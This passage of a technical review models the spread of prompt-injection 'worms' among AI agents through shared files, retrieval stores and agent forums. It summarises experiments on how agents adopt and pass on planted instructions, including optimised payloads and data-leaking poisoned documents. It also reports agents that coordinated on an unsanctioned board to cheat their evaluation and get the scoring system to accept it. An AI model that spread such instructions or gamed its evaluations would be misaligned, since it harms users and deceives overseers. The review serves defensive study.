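The models so far change one agent at a time, but in others a single event changes every member of a group. Arenas and colleagues note, following Llabrés and colleagues, that a pairwise process that changes one node per interaction cannot reproduce such a rule exactly. If one of the report's four readers is infected and a single event infects the other three, the number of infected readers jumps from one to four. A pairwise process has to pass through two and three, where recovery may interrupt it. Changing the weights doesn't remove these intermediate states.

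Group and pairwise models can still agree on average. Llabrés and colleagues describe earlier work on populations that contain every possible group of a given size. That work found that the linear rule with simultaneous changes gave the same average behaviour as a pairwise model, except for its speed, but that nonlinear rules did not.

A simultaneous rule usually doesn't describe document exposure. One edit contaminates the file for all its readers, but they open it and adopt its content separately. One agent may open the file on Monday and another on Thursday, after an operator has corrected it. Software that puts the same text into every agent's context at the start of a round comes closest to a simultaneous rule, though each agent still produces its own output.

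Readers that run the same model may still all adopt the content, which the earlier calculation of outbreak probabilities treated as a single joint event. They can do so at different times, because wording that works on the model will work on one reader on Monday and another on Thursday. A modeller can represent this by giving each document a second property, whether its wording works, and letting readers adopt independently once that property is fixed. The correlation between readers then comes from the document, so no two agents need to change at once.

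### Documents as nodes

A pairwise graph most easily gives the same prediction when it is bipartite, with both agents and documents as nodes. Every transmission in the two-equation model involves one agent and one document, so all interactions are pairwise, but the bipartite graph can still represent group effects that an agent-only projection cannot.

Pérez-Reche describes the same situation in ecology, where species compete for shared resources without interacting directly. If the resources adjust quickly, a modeller can eliminate them from the equations, but the remaining equations then contain terms involving three or more species. Keeping the resources as variables keeps every interaction pairwise.

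Eliminating documents has the same effect. If documents change quickly, the earlier formula f(i) = a·gi/(δ + gi) gives a reader's risk from i infected writers, where g is the rate of contamination per writer, δ the cleaning rate and a the infection rate. When gi is much smaller than δ, this is approximately

f(i) ≈ (ag/δ)·[i − (g/δ)·i²]

The term i² contains products of two writers' states because both writers contaminate the same file. These products make the reader's risk seem to depend on the two writers jointly, although the writers don't influence each other. The products disappear when the model includes the file as a node.

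A graph with documents as nodes preserves several things that an agent-only projection loses:

- **Readerships.** The two collections of Liu and Schaposnik produce different graphs, because each document has its own links.
- **Contamination that outlasts its writer.** Pérez-Reche notes that eliminating a slow variable leaves a memory term in the other equations. Without the document, an agent's risk today would depend on which writers were infected last week.
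- **Directions.** Separate links for reading and writing distinguish an agent that can contaminate a file from one that only reads it.

For popular documents, the graph is also much smaller than the projection, because each reader adds only one reading link.

If an agent needs two contaminated documents before it adopts the content, its risk depends on both documents at once and the interaction is no longer pairwise. Adding an agent state can make it pairwise again. The first contaminated document moves the agent from "susceptible" to "has read one", and the second infects it, so each event involves one agent and one document. The agent returns to "susceptible" when it forgets the first document. This works only if the agent can combine texts it read at different times and the model doesn't count a second reading of the same file.

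### What an infection curve cannot identify

In the simplicial model, groups of three add a term proportional to ρ²(1−ρ) to the mean-field equation. An ordinary graph can produce the same term if, in addition to normal transmission along links, each susceptible agent checks two random neighbours at rate c and adopts the content when both are infected. In a well-mixed population, both are infected with probability ρ², so this threshold rule adds c·ρ²(1−ρ).

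With μ = 0.2 and c = 0.5 per day, the rescaled rate c/μ is 2.5. If λ = 0.8 for the ordinary links, the equation is identical to the one for groups of three with λ_Δ = 2.5. The critical mass and the infected state are therefore the same, although this population has no groups. Pérez-Reche concludes that one cannot tell from such an equation for ρ whether the reinforcement comes from group structure or from a nonlinear rule on a graph. The earlier result on interacting contagions adds a third possibility, that neither contagion involves reinforcement.

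For shared documents, the first two explanations differ in whether the infected sources must be in the same document. An experimenter can expose some agents to two infected writers in one document and others to one infected writer in each of two documents. If only the first arrangement raises adoption above the level expected from independent sources, the group matters. If both raise it equally, a rule that counts sources across all documents is enough.

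### Inferring the type of contagion from infection histories

When an experiment isn't possible, an operator can look at the order in which nodes were infected. The classifier of Cencetti and colleagues uses two main clues from this order. In a simple contagion, nodes with many neighbours tend to be infected early. Under their threshold rule, a node is infected once a certain share of its neighbours is infected, which can delay infection in nodes with many neighbours. In a group contagion, nodes that belong to many triangles relative to their number of neighbours tend to be infected early.

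The first clue alone separated threshold contagion from the other types with a score of 0.95 on workplace contacts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The full classifier combines four such correlations. It was almost perfect when the researchers trained and tested it on the same network, compared with the 84 per cent mentioned earlier for nine networks together. It often misclassified each of the study's two group models as the other, so the researchers merged them into one category.

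The method doesn't require the state of each node's neighbours or the full network. Trained on artificial networks with statistics similar to those of the workplace, it still classified 85 per cent of outbreaks on the real workplace network correctly. It was unreliable when trained on one network and tested on a very different one.

All the outbreaks were simulated on human contact and email networks, and infected nodes never recovered, although preliminary tests with an SIR model gave similar results. The threshold was a share of neighbours rather than a fixed number. If an agent needs two contaminated sources however many documents it reads, the pattern may be different, because agents that read many documents would reach two sources sooner.

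No classifier can tell apart models that make the same predictions. In their study of transformability, Xie and colleagues trained a classifier on node degree and infection order to distinguish contagion on hypergraphs from contagion on simplicial complexes. Its performance fell as they adjusted the infection rates towards the point where the two processes are equivalent.

Other methods reconstruct unknown groups from the states of their members over time. According to Pérez-Reche, these methods assume a particular type of dynamics, and the data needed to estimate group effects grows exponentially with the number of members involved. An operator with access logs already knows the groups and only has to estimate f. The simplest estimate of f(i) is the number of adoptions while i sources were infected, divided by the total time susceptible agents spent in that situation.

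In an invented example, agents adopt the content 50 times in 1,000 agent-days with one infected source and 30 times in 200 agent-days with two. The estimates are f(1) = 0.05 and f(2) = 0.15 per day, so the second source appears to triple the risk instead of doubling it. But if f were linear, at least 30 of the 80 adoptions would still occur under two sources about one time in twenty. With four times as much data and the same estimated rates, a result this far from linear would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. Even a much larger log could not replace random assignment, because agents differ in susceptibility, as described earlier.

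### The simplest adequate model for each prediction

| Prediction | Simplest adequate model | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Weighted projection, with f(1) as the rate per shared document | Large groups with reinforcement, or groups with direct links inside them, need equations that track several members at once |
| Average growth | Weighted projection if f is close to linear, otherwise a group model with the measured f | Long-lived documents need nodes of their own, because they delay growth and cause reinfection |
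| Outbreak probability | Random process on a graph with documents as nodes, including whether each document's wording works | A weighted projection is enough if f is linear and readers adopt independently |
| Bistability | Mean-field equation with the measured f | Uneven group sizes and overlap can shift or remove the bistable range, so they need a group model |
| Who is infected next | Readership lists with the current state of each agent and document | A weighted projection is enough if f is linear and documents don't stay contaminated after their writers recover |

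## Measured spread through shared files and retrieval stores

Choosing among these models requires measurements of how often a single reading leads to adoption, how long contaminated files stay in use and who reads them. The most detailed figures come from *Share-Borne AI Virus*, where assistants are connected only through the files their users exchange. Its logs record reading, writing and memory separately, so they show at which step an infection fails.

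### Assistants that share only files

The researchers built 36 simulated workflows, half set at work and half in private life, with 3 to 12 people each. A fixed schedule of 10 to 20 time steps determines which files each person's assistant reads, writes or edits. At the start, one file contains a planted goal, which ranges from preferring a soft drink to repeatedly running an attacker's software.

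All the assistants in a workflow use the same language model and run in OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal agents. The researchers ran each workflow twice with each of four models and counted an agent as infected once its memory held the planted goal. The first hop is infection from the original file, the second is infection from a file written by an agent infected at the first hop, and so on.

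They also ran three larger workflows once with each model, using 30 agents and up to 60 time steps, and starting with three contaminated files. The early reproduction number in the last column is the average number of other agents infected by each agent that caught the infection in the first 15 steps.

| Model | Infected agents, 36 workflows | Adoption after one contaminated read | Runs that reached a fourth hop | Infected agents, 30-agent runs | Early R, 30-agent runs |
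|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 0.69 | 24% | 60–80% | 1.32 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 0.76 | 44% | 77–97% | 2.12 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 0.94 | 61% | 90–100% | 1.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 1.00 | 76% | 90–100% | 1.59 |

Many chains stopped only because the workflow ended. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate that a chain continues to the next hop with probability 0.71 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.84 for Kimi-K2.6, 0.93 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.98 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

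### Exposure as the bottleneck

Agents that read a contaminated file usually adopted its content, but when a clean agent read a file, the probability that the file was contaminated was only 0.18 to 0.55, depending on the model. This probability corresponds to y, the contaminated share of documents, in the earlier two-equation model.

When the planted goal failed to spread, it was usually because infected agents left it out of the files they wrote. They almost always kept it in memory for at least 15 time steps, but only 69 per cent of their files contained it. The share was 83 to 86 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and about half that for the other two models. Multiplying these shares by the adoption rates gives the chance that an infected agent's file would infect a clean reader, which is about 29 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 85 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

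In the 30-agent runs, 42 agents were never infected. Of these, 25 had read no file that the study's language-model judge found contaminated. The other 17 had read at least one but not adopted its content, and 15 of them were GPT-5.6 Luna agents. Differences in adoption therefore matter for Luna, the most resistant model, whereas uninfected agents of the other three models escaped mainly because they read no contaminated file.

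### One contaminated file is usually enough

In the 30-agent runs, 286 agents that had not started with a planted file became infected. Of these, 256 (90 per cent) had read no file judged to be contaminated before the one that infected them. The true share may be a little lower because some files were not judged. If agents needed to read two contaminated files before adopting the content, all 286 would have read an earlier one.

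Simple contagion predicts a similar figure. If each contaminated read acts independently at the adoption rates in the table, roughly 85 to 90 per cent of infected agents should adopt the content from the first contaminated file they read. The remaining tenth isn't evidence of reinforcement, because agents that don't adopt the content from one file can still adopt it from the next by chance.

These adoption rates also leave little room for reinforcement. Even perfect reinforcement could add nothing for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and only ten percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna, where two independent reads would already infect 90 per cent of agents (1 − 0.31²).

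One observation fits independent reads less well. A GPT-5.6 Luna agent read six contaminated file versions without adopting the goal. If each read independently had a 69 per cent chance of passing on the goal, this would happen less than once in a thousand cases. The result suggests that some agents resist more than others, or that repeated versions of the same text don't act as separate exposures. Either would make additional files less effective than independent exposure predicts, the opposite of reinforcement.

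### Files that keep infecting new readers

In one DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, an agent wrote a contaminated file at step 5 that directly infected 14 agents over the next 41 steps. Those 14 went on to infect eight more, directly or indirectly, so the file accounts for 22 of the run's 30 infections. The median delay between the writing of a contaminated file and an infection from it was only three steps.

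A pairwise graph could still reproduce this run, because the file's author also stayed infected. In another DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, the agent that held one of the planted files read it but did not adopt the goal. Three other agents later read the same file and adopted the goal. Together with the 22 agents infected further down their chains, they make up 25 of the run's 28 infections. A graph of agents alone has no infected agent at the start of these chains, so it would have to show them as three unrelated introductions. A graph that includes documents as nodes shows that all three began with the same file.

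Contaminated files can also restart an outbreak that seems to be over. In a GPT-OSS-120B run, the chain from one planted file produced no new infections for 23 steps and then infected five more agents, so 20 quiet steps would not have been enough to declare the outbreak finished.

A minority of agents caused most of the transmissions. Of the 318 agents infected in the 30-agent runs, 53 per cent infected nobody, while the 20 per cent that infected the most others caused 69 per cent of the transmissions. Chance explains part of this concentration. Because 32 of the 318 started with a planted file, infected agents caused at most 286 further infections, an average of 0.9 each. If they all had that same expected number and differed only by luck, 41 per cent would infect nobody and the top 20 per cent would cause about 53 per cent of the transmissions.

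The excess over chance came from a few widely read agents. The three largest spreaders infected 19, 16 and 12 others, and each was the agent whose files had the most readers in its run. No GPT-5.6 Luna agent infected more than three others. Among agents infected by step 30, the top 20 per cent still caused 62 per cent of the transmissions, so the pattern isn't explained by late infections having little time to spread.

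### What 30 agents can reveal about growth

The early values of R, between 1.3 and 2.1, are lower than the adoption rates might suggest, partly because the populations were small. The three DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs had 90 agents in total, and 29 were infected by step 15, so R could not have exceeded 3.1 even if those 29 had caused every infection. This limit also helps explain why DeepSeek-V4-Pro's early R is only 20 per cent higher than GPT-5.6 Luna's, although its contaminated content passes from writer to reader almost three times as reliably.

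The number of infected agents grew roughly linearly, by about one every two time steps. The researchers attribute this to the limited rate of file exchange between agents. Linear growth doesn't rule out the standard models, which predict exponential growth only while infection is rare. These runs began with three contaminated files among 30 agents, so infection didn't stay rare for long. A logistic curve that rises from 10 to 90 per cent stays within five percentage points, or one or two of the 30 agents, of a straight line.

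The experiments also did not test for bistability, which would require running the same workflow with different numbers of planted files. The 36 workflows always had one planted file, and the larger ones always had three. The researchers designed the larger workflows so that outbreaks would not die out. Infected agents almost never lost the planted goal, so small outbreaks could not return to zero through recovery. A test would therefore need regular memory resets as well.

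With GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6, the infected share in individual workflows ranged from zero to 100 per cent, even among workflows with similar activity. This range does not by itself show two stable states, because simple contagion can produce it by chance when an outbreak starts from one file among at most 12 agents. The planted file infected nobody in about a fifth of the runs with these two models.

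### Why readers per file did not predict outbreak size

Across the four models, *Share-Borne AI Virus* found no relationship between the number of readers per file and the size of outbreaks, although a hypergraph model might suggest that more readers would mean larger outbreaks. The correlation between the infected share and each of nine structural measures, including readers per file, lay between −0.05 and 0.07.

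This is weaker evidence against group models than it seems. The pooled figure covers 144 runs, in which chance alone could produce correlations of up to about 0.16 in either direction. Most of the variation came from differences between the language models. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the infection reached nearly every agent in almost any workflow, so the number of readers could make little difference. The researchers also built the schedules so that, in every workflow, the infection could reach all agents through some sequence of files.

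An average over all files may also be the wrong measure. In St-Onge and colleagues' equations, the largest groups can dominate the spread without changing the average much. The researchers themselves suggest the outcome depends on which files the infection reaches and how widely those files circulate. For GPT-5.6 Luna alone, the correlation with readers per file was −0.33, but the researchers don't interpret such results because they made so many comparisons.

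The data therefore support group models only in showing that a single widely read file can cause a large part of an outbreak. They don't show that average readership predicts the size of the outbreak, and they cover only small populations with few very popular files.

### The effect of optimised text and an outside service

The planted text was far from a typical contaminated document, because an AI search agent revised it for each language model until at least half of the test runs reached a second hop. This took 109 trial runs for GPT-OSS-120B and 4,002 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers stopped a search against a fifth model, Grok 4.6, after 571 trial runs because of the cost. At that point, about 20% of runs reached a second hop.

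Such a search favours text that works on a single reading, so the evidence for simple contagion applies mainly to optimised instructions. The search would probably have discarded a false claim that readers believe only after several sources confirm it. When the researchers replaced the mostly harmless goals with security-critical ones, the share of GPT-5.6 Luna runs in which any agent became infected fell from 80 to 56 per cent.

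In the main experiments, infected agents also sent their new files to an outside service run by the attacker, which inserted a fresh copy of the full text. The agents still had to remember the goal and start the exchange, but copying errors could not accumulate from one hop to the next. The researchers tested a version without the service on a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In that test, the planted file infected at least one agent in 38 per cent of runs, and 21 per cent of agents became infected overall. These figures use a stricter definition of infection, which requires an agent to also retain the instructions for spreading the goal.

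The chain without the service weakened mainly because agents left the content out of the files they wrote. They omitted it from 32 per cent of files at the first hop and about 65 per cent at the second and third, though the later figures come from few files. Because the model, the text and the amount of optimisation all differed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the service.

Where an agent stores the content also affects whether it survives. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studied ideas that spread between agents in a chain. Infection rates stayed high over successive hops, mostly because agents copied the text word for word. The successful copies were usually in a file that the software loads at the start of every session. When agents stored the content elsewhere, they often missed or dismissed it later and did not try to pass it on. A stored document can therefore remain contaminated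 but have almost no chance of reaching an agent's context.

Another limitation is that the simulated users follow the schedule whatever their files contain, whereas a real colleague might notice a strange paragraph and delete it. The results are best read as showing that files can sustain several hops of infection, not as estimating how fast this would happen in an office.

### A pairwise forecast for 40,000 agents

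Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, use an ordinary SIS model to project spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. They measured the success rate in 2,250 trials on five language models. A trial succeeded if the target agent stored the planted instructions, carried them out after a restart and passed them on. The rate was 63 per cent overall and ranged from 40 per cent for the most resistant model to 84 per cent for the least.

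The other inputs are assumptions. Every infected agent meets k = 5 peers per interaction cycle, and operators clean 5 per cent of infected agents per cycle. With success rate q, Zhang and colleagues convert both figures to continuous rates and divide:

R = ln(1 + kq) / −ln(1 − 0.05)

R is 1.10/0.051, or about 21, for q = 0.40 and 1.65/0.051, or about 32, for q = 0.84. The predicted long-run infected fraction, 1 − 1/R, is 95 to 97 per cent. If operators clean half of the infected agents per cycle, this fraction falls to between 37 and 58 per cent.

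These values are more than ten times the early R in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, although the measured success rates are similar. The difference comes mostly from the assumed contacts. With 5 per cent cleaning, an infection lasts 20 cycles on average, so an infected agent has about 100 encounters with peers. In the 30-agent workflows, agents could infect others only when a scheduled task led someone to open one of their files, and few clean agents soon remained. Zhang and colleagues present their curves as a projection and expect real spread to be slower than in their tests.

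A model that assumes a fixed number of new encounters per cycle describes shared documents poorly. A file with five other readers can expose only those five, however long its writer stays infected, although they can be exposed again if they recover and reread it. Assuming five new encounters per cycle therefore overestimates exposure through such a file and underestimates it through a widely read one.

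Uneven readerships also make the average misleading. Suppose that 99 of every 100 files have four readers besides the writer and one has 104, so the average is five. An infected agent that writes to one of its files at random then exposes 21.5 others on average, because an agent is more likely to belong to the large readership than to any one of the small ones. At a success rate of 63 per cent, that is 13.5 new infections instead of 3.2. The one popular file accounts for 85 per cent of the exposures, so the number of new infections varies widely between writes. The SIS projection omits this variation and the resulting chance that an outbreak dies out early.

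Two of the three routes in *AgentWorm* depended on a shared document. Infected agents directed others to a stored web page or an add-on package, and chains along these routes averaged 4.1 and 4.8 hops in a test limited to five. On the third route, agents retold the instructions in their own messages, the wording weakened, and chains averaged only 3.0 hops. Removing the web page or package could stop infection by that route even if thousands of agents remained infected. A model that links only agents cannot represent this removal because it contains no documents.

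### One document in a shared retrieval store

The earlier Morris-II experiment studied email assistants that automatically store incoming messages and retrieve them when drafting new ones. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it used 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages infected a new assistant. At that rate, an infected assistant that sent five messages to clean assistants would infect one of them on average (R = 1).

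In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) examined a document store searched by three agents that retrieve background information, analyse it and write a report. Each query returns the three best-matching documents. The researchers added one contaminated document at a time to 90 harmless ones. Each contaminated document resembled ordinary company policy but led agents to include customer or patient identifiers that the rules prohibit.

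Of 70 such documents, 65 met the researchers' criteria of affecting at least one agent and passing two safety filters. Of these, 34 per cent affected all three agents, 40 per cent affected two and 26 per cent affected one. The contaminated document appeared in nearly all the relevant search results, so the differences come mainly from adoption rather than exposure.

These figures bear on whether readers that run the same model adopt together. If they always did, every document that affected one agent would affect all three. If each agent adopted independently with the same probability, and the average effect were unchanged, 31 per cent of documents would affect three agents, 46 per cent two and 23 per cent one. With 65 documents, the observed figures are compatible with independence. However, the agents had different tasks and later agents could see earlier output, so adoption might be more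 strongly correlated among readers with identical instructions.

Ahad and colleagues also followed 14 of the most effective documents over 20 sessions with four language models. By the fifth session, the share of outputs without prohibited identifiers had fallen to 19 per cent of its initial level, and it was the same in the twentieth. The system writes its own outputs back to the store, so later sessions could retrieve several contaminated texts. Reinforcement could explain the early rise in harm, but so could repeated independent chances to adopt. Many cases had already reached the maximum effect, so the flat curve afterwards doesn't help distinguish between these explanations.

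Removing documents one at a time and rerunning the system identified the contaminated document in 21 of 24 test cases, because the violations stopped without it. In the other three, the model continued to produce patient identifiers from vocabulary in its accumulated outputs. A store can therefore remain contaminated after an operator deletes the original file.

The experiment also shows how retrieval sets a document's effective readership. The researchers rewrote each of five contaminated documents in five ways to make it relevant to fewer kinds of query. The effect declined more when the range of queries narrowed more, with a correlation of 0.86. This is strong evidence of one-to-many exposure, but the study used three agents and one store, and it did not measure a reproduction number or follow infection into other groups.

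Separate tasks can share a store even when there is only one agent. *MURMUR* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that serves several users and keeps a common memory. Ordinary-looking messages from one user can contaminate that memory and later cause the agent to take unintended actions during another user's task. A hypergraph with agents as nodes would have only one node here and could not represent any spread, so the nodes would have to be the users' separate tasks, with the shared memory as the document that connects them.

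### The message board of July 2026

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, which was not part of a contagion experiment. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation reports that the agents ran in separate, isolated software environments (sandboxes) and used the board between 7 and 13 July 2026. They developed a general method of cheating on their evaluation within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it.

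Wu and colleagues cite more than 70,000 messages and files on the board and about 700 agents in the attack. Those agents were 58 per cent of the board's 1,200 users, but this is not an adoption rate because the totals don't show how many users had read about the attack, or how many messages each had read before joining. Some agents may have chosen the same strategy independently because they had similar tasks.

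How the agents found the board is also unclear. Wu and colleagues consider a hidden communication channel, common task inputs, independent discovery and information on the public web, and conclude that they cannot tell which is correct from the agents' convergence on the board. If the agents used a hidden channel, knowledge of the board itself spread from agent to agent. Otherwise, many agents could have arrived separately, and contagion would have begun only once they started reading each other's messages.

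## Discussion threads on Moltbook modelled as hyperedges

Moltbook is a Reddit-style platform where AI agents post, comment and vote in topic communities called submolts. It opened on 28 January 2026, and humans can watch but aren't supposed to take part directly. According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*, the platform claimed about 2.8 million registered agents by the time Meta acquired it in March 2026, though two independent studies found far fewer active ones. A CNBC investigation suggested that humans were directing individual posts. If so, two agents may post the same thing because their operators gave them similar instructions, without either influencing the other.

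In *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies*, Lu, Meng and colleagues apply a version of the simplicial contagion model to discussions on Moltbook. They argue that a few very active agents dominate the groups, which prevents the sudden spread of norms that the model allows. They call this "topological collapse".

### Threads as groups

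Each hyperedge joins the agent that posts and all the agents that comment on the post within a 60-minute window. The table compares the result with the researchers' main human baseline, face-to-face contacts at a conference.

| | Moltbook | Conference |
|---|---|---|
| Agents or people | 23,840 | 403 |
| Groups | 49,519 | 249 |
| Mean group size | 9.93 | 67.88 |
| Overlap | 0.117 | 0.269 |
| Inequality of hyperdegrees (Gini) | 0.863 | 0.371 |

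Overlap here is the average similarity between the neighbourhoods of two agents that share a thread, so it differs from the nesting measures described earlier. The Gini coefficient of 0.863 means a small share of agents accounts for most thread memberships.

The mean group size describes only active discussions. Lu and colleagues report that 93.5 per cent of posts received no reply, but 96.9 per cent of their groups have three or more members. The hypergraph must therefore leave out nearly all unanswered posts. If it included each unanswered post as a group of one, and answered posts averaged 9.93 members, the mean would be about 1.6.

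The data may also lack many comments. Lu and colleagues used 3.16 million comments from January to March, but *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports collecting 3.88 million from the first 12 days alone. Missing comments would make groups look smaller and unanswered posts more common.

The conference groups are questionable too. The researchers define a group as people who are all within 1.5 metres of each other, which is impossible for 68 people. The groups may instead combine chains of contacts or everyone the sensors detected in one period. This matters because Moltbook's apparent collapse is measured against the conference.

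Lu and colleagues also compared Moltbook with 1,000 random hypergraphs that preserved each agent's number of threads and each thread's size. Moltbook's overlap of 0.117 was far above the random level, so it is low only compared with the human networks. They report equally extreme deviations for the Gini coefficient and the mean group size, but the randomisation they describe cannot change either.

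### Removing suspected coordinated accounts

The researchers flagged 66.1 per cent of 174,458 agents as suspected coordinated accounts. They looked for four signals: very high posting volume, posts less than a second apart, duplicated text, and more than ten agents posting in one thread within five seconds. Removing the flagged agents reduced the mean group size from 9.93 to 5.54 and the Gini coefficient from 0.863 to 0.781.

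Lu and colleagues conclude that removal makes the collapse worse. The groups became smaller, but the lower Gini coefficient means activity became somewhat more even. The paper's sensitivity analysis starts from different values, with a mean group size of 5.21 and a Gini coefficient of 0.926 before any removal. The effect on group size is unclear because 5.21 is already below the 5.54 reported after removal.

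It is also uncertain how many of these accounts were coordinated. A manual check of 200 flagged accounts confirmed 94 per cent of them, but nearly all the flags came from rapid posting or duplicated text, which an automated agent can produce alone. The signal for synchronised posting flagged only 27 agents.

### The amplification factor Φ

Lu and colleagues modify the equation of Iacopini and colleagues as follows:

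dρ/dt = −μρ + (1−ρ)[β₁(1+CV²)ρ + β₂Φe^(−λ/C)ρ²]

Pairs transmit at rate β₁ and groups at rate β₂. CV is the standard deviation of the hyperdegrees divided by their mean, so 1 + CV² equals 1 if all agents take part in the same number of threads and increases as participation becomes more uneven.

The exponential term represents a language model's limited context. C is the context length in tokens, and λ is a decay constant, not the rescaled pair rate of earlier sections. The researchers set λ = 1, so even with a context of only 1,000 tokens, the term is 0.999 and has practically no effect.

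The factor Φ combines four properties of the hypergraph:

Φ = c·(1 + αJ)·(1 + CV²)·HIS

- **c** is triadic closure, the share of connected triples of agents in which every pair has met and the three also form a group of their own.
- **J** is the overlap, and α is its weight, which the researchers set to 2 by fitting it to the conference data.
- **1 + CV²** is the same measure of uneven participation as in the pairwise term.
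- **HIS**, the "Hyperedge Irreducibility Score", measures how equal the members of a group are, from 0 for a group dominated by one hub to 1 for complete equality.

The researchers multiply the four factors because they consider each one necessary for group contagion. They don't derive the product from a process in which agents infect each other. In their formula, more overlap always strengthens group contagion, but in the simulations of Maia and colleagues, more nesting shrank the bistable range.

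### Is Moltbook below the bistable regime?

Φ is 0.65 for Moltbook and 1.25 for the conference. Lu and colleagues place the Moltbook value below the threshold for bistability and the conference value above it. But Φ only multiplies β₂, so the threshold depends on the transmission and recovery rates, which are not included in a record of who commented on which thread.

Suppose the whole pairwise term divided by μ is 0.8 in both networks, and there is no context term. The exact solution of the simplicial model then requires a rescaled group rate of at least 2.09 for bistability. The conference reaches this rate when β₂/μ is 1.68, and Moltbook when it is 3.22. Between these two values, only the conference is bistable. Content persuasive enough to raise β₂/μ to 3.22 or more would be bistable on both.

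The researchers tested 500 combinations of α, λ and C. In all of them, the conference's Φ was more than 1.5 times Moltbook's. This was inevitable because Φ does not depend on λ or C, and the ratio varies only between about 1.7 and 2.3 over the tested range of α. The stronger result, that the conference is bistable and Moltbook is not, held in 31 per cent of the combinations.

Lu and colleagues predict that a norm would need a critical mass above 30 per cent on Moltbook, and contrast this with the 6.5 per cent of posts that receive replies. The two percentages aren't comparable, because a critical mass is a share of agents, not posts. Also, a system below the bistable regime has no critical mass.

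### Uneven participation and the equality score

The researchers calculated how much each factor contributes to the conference's higher Φ. Equality within groups accounts for 82 per cent of the gap, closure for 65 per cent, overlap for 32 per cent and uneven participation for −79 per cent. They interpret the negative figure as evidence that hubs suppress contagion by shielding the agents around them.

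The formula instead implies that uneven participation helps contagion, because Φ increases with 1 + CV². Participation is more uneven on Moltbook than at the conference, so replacing Moltbook's value with the conference's lower one would reduce Φ and widen the gap. This is why the contribution is negative.

Unequal participation also strengthens the pairwise term. A Gini coefficient of 0.863 implies that CV² is at least 2.2, so the pairwise term on Moltbook is at least 3.2 times as large as under equal participation. If β₁/μ is 0.4, content that spreads only through pairs dies out under equal participation but settles at 23 per cent or more on Moltbook. The infection-free state is then unstable, so there is no bistability.

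The equality score has problems of its own. Lu and colleagues attribute it to two earlier papers. Landry and Restrepo define no such score, and Aksoy, Joslyn and colleagues (2019), in *Hypernetwork Science via High-Order Hypergraph Walks*, develop measures of distance, centrality and clustering from sequences of overlapping groups. The score is simply 1 minus a Gini coefficient, calculated from the hyperdegrees of the group's members:

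HIS = 1 − (average difference between two members' hyperdegrees)/(2 × average hyperdegree)

An agent's hyperdegree counts its threads across the whole platform, so HIS does not measure how much each agent speaks within a group, although the researchers describe it as participation equality. Suppose three agents each write one comment in a thread. Two appear in no other thread, and the third appears in nine others. Their hyperdegrees are 1, 1 and 10, so the average difference is 6, the average hyperdegree is 4, and HIS is 0.25. The thread looks dominated by a hub even though all three agents contributed equally to it.

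### What changed in the 1,040 simulations

Lu and colleagues also simulated the spread of a norm among 100 agents. They compared groups of three and groups of five with two pairwise conditions, which differed only in that some agents in the second could refuse to interact. They ran each of the four conditions 20 times at each of 13 seed sizes, for a total of 1,040 runs of 500 rounds each. The table shows the average outcomes from a 5 per cent seed.

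| Condition | Rule for adopting the norm | Final share of adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 5% chance for each interaction with an adopter | 91% |
| Pairs that both agree to interact | Same | 92% |
| Groups of three | Certain if both others have adopted | 1.6% |
| Groups of five | Certain if all four others have adopted, 30% chance if three have | 0.3% |

With groups of three, raising the seed from 5 to 15 per cent raised the final share from 1.6 to 97 per cent. At a seed of 10 per cent, some runs ended near 1 per cent and others near 96 per cent, with none in between. Both results are typical signs of bistability.

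The researchers attribute the difference to network structure and state that they held the agents' strategy rules fixed. They did so in a separate game in which the agents decided whether to cooperate, but not for the norm. One adopter could convert its partner in a pair, but an agent in a group needed at least two adopters. The infection function therefore changed with group size, and the earlier results suggest that requiring a second adopter is enough to explain the jump. A fair test would add groups in which each adopter acts independently and pairs in which an agent adopts only after meeting two adopters.

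The published rules also don't reproduce the results. Agents can't abandon the norm under these rules, so the share of adopters should never fall below the seed. With five adopters and about 133 random groups of three per round, an average of 0.78 agents would be grouped with two adopters in the first round and adopt with certainty. According to a mean-field calculation, nearly everyone would adopt within about ten rounds.

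Adopters must therefore have abandoned the norm in some unreported way, and a single constant rate of abandonment cannot explain both outcomes. For the norm to shrink from 5 per cent in groups of three, about 16 per cent of adopters would have to drop it each round. At that rate it would also disappear in the pairwise conditions, because an adopter there converts at most 0.15 others per round. The reported 91 per cent implies that only about 1.3 per cent of adopters dropped it per round.

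### The test with 22 language models

In a further experiment, agents based on 22 language models from ten vendors discussed a proposed norm of stating a confidence level and giving numbered reasons in technical discussions. The agents had supportive, neutral or opposed personas. For eight rounds, the software placed them in random pairs, groups of three, groups of five, or a "star" in which one agent joined every thread. After reading the thread, each agent wrote a reply and gave the norm a support score from 0 to 100. Agents with a final score above 50 counted as adopters.

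Lu and colleagues stress that the equality score hardly varied between models. In random pairs, it was exactly zero for all 22 models because the score is defined only for groups of at least three, and the experiment assigned zero where there were none. In the other conditions, the software decided which agents met, so the score reflects the schedule and would be much the same if the agents had written random text.

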